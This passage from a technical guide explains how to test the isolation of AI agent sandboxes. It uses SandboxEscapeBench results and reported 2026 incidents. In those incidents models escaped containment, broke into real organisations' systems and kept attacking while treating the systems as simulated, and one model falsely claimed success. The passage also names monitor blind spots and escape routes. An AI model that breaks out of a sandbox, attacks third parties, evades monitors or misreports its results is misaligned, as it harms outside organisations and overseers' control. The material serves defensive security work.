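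Edera's *Rethinking AI Hypervisors for Modern ML Workloads* questions the containment plan. It warns that sending all device traffic through hypervisor cores could create a bottleneck, and that using a separate detector for each kind of model undermines the aim of a general system. It compares burning down a data centre to science fiction. It adds that an agent with permission to change code or manage servers can do harm without escaping. This last objection is correct, but it applies to every sandbox, including those Edera sells.

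Edera sees the proposal's lasting value in the idea that a hypervisor for AI models could be much simpler than an ordinary one. If a machine runs one model on its own cores, the hypervisor doesn't need second-stage page tables or a way to share processors between guests, and the model can handle its own interrupts. Edera has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but the reasoning is sound for the CPU side, because leaving out code also leaves out any bugs it would have contained. The hypervisor would be simplified much less if it also had to contain a full GPU driver.

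An operator could adopt other parts of the proposal without waiting for new chips. The example company could require five of seven people to approve any loosening of the GPU server's network rules, let any three of the seven tighten them, and have the server disconnect itself when its monitoring system stops responding.

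## Testing whether the isolation holds

The example service now depends on dozens of settings across two sets of machines and a key server, and mistakes in them often cause no error message. If an agent's internet connection is left open, the agent still fixes a customer's failing test just as well, so the company may not notice the connection until someone looks for it.

### A test procedure

The engineers can test the service in five steps:

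1. List the properties that the service promises.
2. For each property, attempt something it forbids and something similar that it allows.
3. Request the decryption key with faulty evidence as well as correct evidence.
4. Put a second boundary around any test that might end in an escape.
5. Repeat the tests after every change.

Each property has to be specific enough for one experiment to disprove it. "Code in the sandbox can reach only the code host and the package registry" is specific enough, because one connection to any other address disproves it, while "The agent's network is secure" is too vague.

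| Promise | Attempt that should fail | Attempt that should succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Only the inference server reads the weights | Read a marker from another program, virtual machine or device | Read it from the inference server |
| The weights don't change after loading | Write to their pages from every core | Write before the loader removes permission |
| Generated code reaches only approved sites | Contact an outside test server, both directly and through every permitted service | Install a package |
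| Customers' sandboxes can't exchange data | Search one sandbox for another's marker | Find the marker in its own sandbox |
| Outbound data stays under the limit | Exceed the limit from several GPU servers at once | Send an ordinary reply |

The marker is a file of random bytes that the engineers store the same way as the real data, so a forbidden read that succeeds doesn't expose any weights. The last column catches tests that pass only because something is broken.

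Engineers should check the outside test server's log to find out whether a forbidden connection worked, because a program in the sandbox may get an error message even when its data arrived.

Permitted services need their own tests, since an attacker who takes one over can use its connections. The engineers should list everything each service can reach, then do the same for the machines on that list.

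Two settings can pass the same test and still differ in how easily someone could undo them. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring* describes a scale for this from the Agent Sandbox Taxonomy, a project that appeared in March 2026:

| Score | How strong the restriction is |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing enforces it |
| 1 | The program can ignore it |
| 2 | The program can't bypass it, but an operator could change it |
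| 3 | The kernel enforces it and can't lift it again |
| 4 | The resource isn't in the sandbox at all |

The example agent's credentials would score 4, because the real key stays on the gateway. The project has scored 26 products, almost all from their documentation, and provides a probe that customers can run in a real sandbox.

### Requests for the key that should fail

A key server that approves every request would pass a test that used only the correct loader. The engineers should therefore create a test key that protects nothing and request it with faulty evidence.

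| Faulty request | Mistake it would reveal |
|---|---|
| Loader with one changed byte | The server doesn't compare measurements |
| Genuine loader that the company has withdrawn | Old versions are still on the approved list |
| Evidence from an earlier request | The server accepts replays |
| Correct evidence with a different one-time public key | The host could substitute its own key |
| GPU in developer mode, or with confidential mode off | The server checks only the CPU |
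| Genuine processor that isn't on the company's list | The server accepts any real chip |
| Correct evidence while the attestation service is offline | The server releases keys it can't check |

Each faulty request should have only one fault, and the server's log should show the expected reason for refusing it. If the test loader's certificate has also expired, for example, the refusal doesn't show whether the server compares measurements. The engineers should also request the key with correct evidence before and after the faulty requests, to confirm that the server was working throughout.

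These tests can't detect an attacker who has extracted a genuine attestation key, as TEE.fail did, because evidence forged with that key passes the server's checks.

### A second boundary around the test

An AI agent can look for escape routes that the author of a test script didn't think of. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic asks outside organisations to use such an agent before they run cybersecurity tests on its unreleased models. The agent studies the sandbox's configuration and then tries to escape, and it is told to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise it closely, and the sandbox has no internet access and ideally sits inside a second sandbox.

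*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) introduces SandboxEscapeBench, which tests whether an agent can escape from a container. The agent works in a container nested inside a virtual machine. A file in the virtual machine, outside the container, holds a secret string called the flag. An agent that escapes from the container can read the flag but is still inside the virtual machine.

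The test counts a run as a success only if the agent submits the exact flag. This matters because some models report their own work unreliably. DeepSeek-R1 wrongly claimed success in 87% of its failed runs.

The outer boundary needs testing too. During development, models found four unintended ways to reach the flag, two of which used default login details in the virtual machine. Marchand and colleagues closed these routes and read the transcripts of successful runs to look for more.

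The benchmark has 18 tasks, each with a known weakness that the researchers planted. Four tasks concern the software that manages groups of containers, eight concern the container runtime, and six concern the kernel. Experts rated the tasks from 1 to 5 for difficulty. Each model tried every task five times, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per run.

Of the first models tested, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 did best, escaping in about half of their runs. They did well on the easiest tasks, which reproduce common configuration mistakes, and succeeded 40% of the time at level 3. No model solved any task at levels 4 or 5.

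Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced less than five months after releasing Opus 4.5, solved every task at least once in five runs. It had a budget of 100 million tokens per run, 40 times as much as the earlier models. Success rates rose steadily with the budget in the original tests, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra tokens. The cause makes little difference to a defender, because an attacker can also buy more tokens, and many of the original runs cost about $1.

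In all 14 of Mythos Preview's failed runs, the sandbox stopped responding, typically because the model had crashed it while attempting an exploit. The example service should therefore treat an unexplained crash in an agent's microVM as a possible attack.

SandboxEscapeBench tests whether agents can escape from containers with known weaknesses. It doesn't show that they can escape from a patched and carefully configured one. It also didn't test escapes from hypervisors, so the results provide no evidence about Firecracker. They do support the UK National Cyber Security Centre's advice, which Marchand and colleagues cite, to use a hypervisor as a minimum and also restrict the container inside it.

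### What a pass shows

When a fixed test passes, the current configuration has blocked a particular attempt. This is good evidence of a simple property, such as a machine being unable to contact an outside server directly, but much weaker evidence that nobody can escape.

Suppose an agent tries to escape *n* times and always fails. If the attempts are independent, the highest success rate *p* still plausible at the 95% confidence level satisfies (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

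| Failed attempts | Success rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |

Even if 1,000 escape attempts all fail, the company should allow for three escapes in the next 1,000. This estimate assumes future attackers are like the agent in the test. A newer model, or the same model with a larger budget, might succeed much more often.

An agent may also fail to escape for reasons unrelated to the sandbox. In 92% of its failed runs on SandboxEscapeBench, GPT-5.2 stopped before using up its budget. The engineers can check for this by first giving the agent a copy of the sandbox with a deliberate weakness. If it can't escape from the copy, its failure to escape from the real sandbox is only weak evidence that the isolation holds.

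A passing test result also goes out of date. In its report on a July 2026 security incident, OpenAI warns that several seemingly unrelated changes can combine over days or weeks to open a gap. The example company should run the fixed tests automatically after any change to its software, firmware, network rules or permitted services. The agent's search takes longer, so the company could run it after major changes and when more capable models are released.

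### Anthropic's tests with an open connection

In July 2026, Anthropic searched 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity tests for signs that a model had reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six runs, Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The prompts said there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration at Irregular, a company that ran the tests with Anthropic, had left the connection open.

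The search missed a fourth incident, from January 2026, which Anthropic found in August while gathering transcripts for an outside review. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no other cases as serious. OpenAI also reported that its models had internet access during similar tests because of a misconfiguration at Irregular.

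Trying once to contact an outside server from each test machine could have revealed the open connection before the tests began. Instead, Anthropic had to find the incidents by their effects. In the first search, these appeared in about one of every 23,500 runs. The company acknowledged that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It now wants testers to verify that configuration before every evaluation.

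Anthropic also now advises testers to write "You should not access the internet" in prompts instead of "You do not have internet access", because a model that believes the second sentence may mistake real systems for part of the exercise.

Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By September it had concluded that the models had also been reckless and reasoned in a biased way about whether the internet was real. In replays, Claude Mythos 5 continued its attack when the researchers made it clearer that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The example company therefore shouldn't rely on a model to notice an open connection and leave it alone.

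### OpenAI's repairs

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how, in July 2026, models under test reached the internet through a package service that OpenAI let their sandboxes use, and then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

OpenAI says it designed its repairs on the assumption that an attacker may already control a sandbox, a service or a whole machine. High-risk or untrusted model code must now run in sandboxes based on virtual machines. Two separate layers restrict its network access, one at the sandbox and the other in the surrounding cluster's infrastructure. OpenAI also designed the controls to stop a hijacked sandbox or service from changing its own network rules.

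OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing the services that sandboxes can still reach, so that none of them offers an easier way out. High-risk code can't have internet access, even through another machine, and can get web pages only from a cache.

OpenAI also expanded its monitoring of models' reasoning and actions. It expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. The company says its new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face.

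On September 20, another incident tested the repairs when an internal model found a configuration mistake in DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, and got limited internet access. Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026) reports that the monitoring system detected the access within 15 minutes. The run should then have stopped automatically but didn't, and someone cancelled it by hand about two and a half hours later. OpenAI added blocks at two independent layers.

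An alarm is of limited use if nothing stops the machine, so the example company should test the alarm and the stopping mechanism together. An engineer can run a harmless program that triggers the alarm and measure how long the machine keeps running.

OpenAI paused its most advanced training after the September incident and had teams of AI agents attack isolated copies of its infrastructure. The agents had access to code and configuration details. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's isolated red-team AI agents built a hidden CPU cache channel* (2026), their goals were to reach the internet, cross an internal security boundary, or communicate between isolated sandboxes. OpenAI also ran some tests in which the agents started with full control of a host machine, outside their sandbox and past the monitors, to see whether the remaining layers would still keep them off the internet.

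OpenAI had kept a few connections for metrics, logging and authentication. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the agents found flaws in almost all of these services, which gave them limited internet access. They also escaped from virtual machines. ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the agents found no way to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors. That claim is narrower than saying they found no way out, and it depends on the monitors working.

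OpenAI fixed the flaws, tightened its network restrictions and resumed training on October 1. Its most advanced models now train without internet access and use stored copies of web pages instead. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two outside AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, tested parts of OpenAI's systems and found several weaknesses, including one that could have kept hundreds of an agent's actions from being monitored. OpenAI told METR and Redwood it had patched all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations hadn't verified this.

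### Bad configuration or capable agents

The TechRadar article argues that the main problem is badly built sandboxes, and that the July incident would have gone very differently with a properly configured one. Its author runs Coder, which sells development environments, and so has a commercial interest in the argument, but most of the incidents described here fit it. Configuration mistakes opened the connection in all four of Anthropic's cases, in OpenAI's tests at Irregular, and on September 20.

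The July incident fits less well because the models used a previously unknown flaw in the package service. A check would have shown that the settings were as OpenAI intended. Dinaburg (2026) reports in *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* that an AI agent escaped from an ordinary virtual machine three times, even though Dinaburg updated the software after each of the first two escapes. OpenAI's agents found new flaws in an environment that the company had spent months strengthening.

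The TechRadar article is still partly right about the July incident. A single flaw was enough to cause it because the design relied so heavily on one service, and a second, independent block on outgoing connections might have contained it. Configuration seems to explain most of the incidents, but the most damaging one also required models that could break software the operators had reason to trust.

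The company should check the settings first, because this takes little effort and would prevent the common failures. It then has to assume that a capable agent will sometimes break a boundary that passed every test. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents improve. The company can still make such breaks rarer and limit what each one exposes.

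### Faster patches and less exposed software

Suppose researchers publish 12 serious flaws a year in the software on the sandbox's boundary, and the company takes 30 days to install each fix. The sandbox then has an average of about one known, unpatched flaw at any time (12 × 30/365). If the company installs fixes within two days, the average falls to 0.07. Removing half of the exposed software would probably halve that average, and would also remove some flaws that nobody has found yet.

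Installing every new release promptly may not be enough. OpenAI's agents found a way to exploit a flaw in Brotli, a widely used compression tool. According to The Straits Times, Brotli's developers had fixed the cause in the source code in February 2026, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but didn't release a new version at the time. Users who waited for a release stayed exposed for months, during which anyone could study the fix.

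The company should therefore follow source code changes in the programs on its boundary and be ready to build a fixed version itself. This is much easier for a microVM monitor with six devices than for one that emulates a whole PC. Automated tests also help engineers install a patch quickly by checking within minutes that the isolation still works.

### Layers that share a flaw

If two layers each have a 1% chance of failing in a given year, and they fail independently, the chance that both fail is 1% × 1%, or 0.01%. But two firewalls may run the same software or accept the same administrator's password, in which case one flaw can open both.

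Let *s* be the chance of a shared flaw that breaks every layer, and *r* the chance that a layer fails for some other reason. The chance that all *n* layers fail is then

*s* + (1 − *s*)*r*ⁿ.

In the table, each layer still has a total failure rate of 1%. Only the shared part changes.

| Layers | No shared flaw | 0.1% chance of a shared flaw | 0.5% chance of a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
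| 2 | 0.01% | 0.11% | 0.50% |
| 3 | 0.0001% | 0.10% | 0.50% |

With a 0.5% chance of a shared flaw, two layers fail together 50 times as often as they would if their failures were independent. A third layer with the same flaw adds almost no protection. The company would gain more by giving the second layer different software and a different administrator.

A monitor can also share a weakness with the model it watches. In Anthropic's tests, new monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to treat the model's surroundings as simulated. In the same tests, Anthropic's new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught the behaviour.

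Even layers with no software in common aren't fully independent, because a skilled attacker is more likely to break each of them. Suppose one attacker in ten can break either layer half the time, and the others succeed 1% of the time. The average chance of breaking a given layer is 5.9%, so if the layers were independent, the chance of breaking both would be 0.35%. The actual chance is 2.5%, about seven times higher, and nearly all of it comes from the skilled attackers.

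The company can test whether its layers share a weakness by giving up one on purpose, as OpenAI did in its extra tests. An engineer logs in to one of the agents' hosts as an administrator, to simulate a complete escape from the microVM, and tries every forbidden connection again. If one succeeds, the network rules depended on the host, so the microVM and the network rules count as only one layer.
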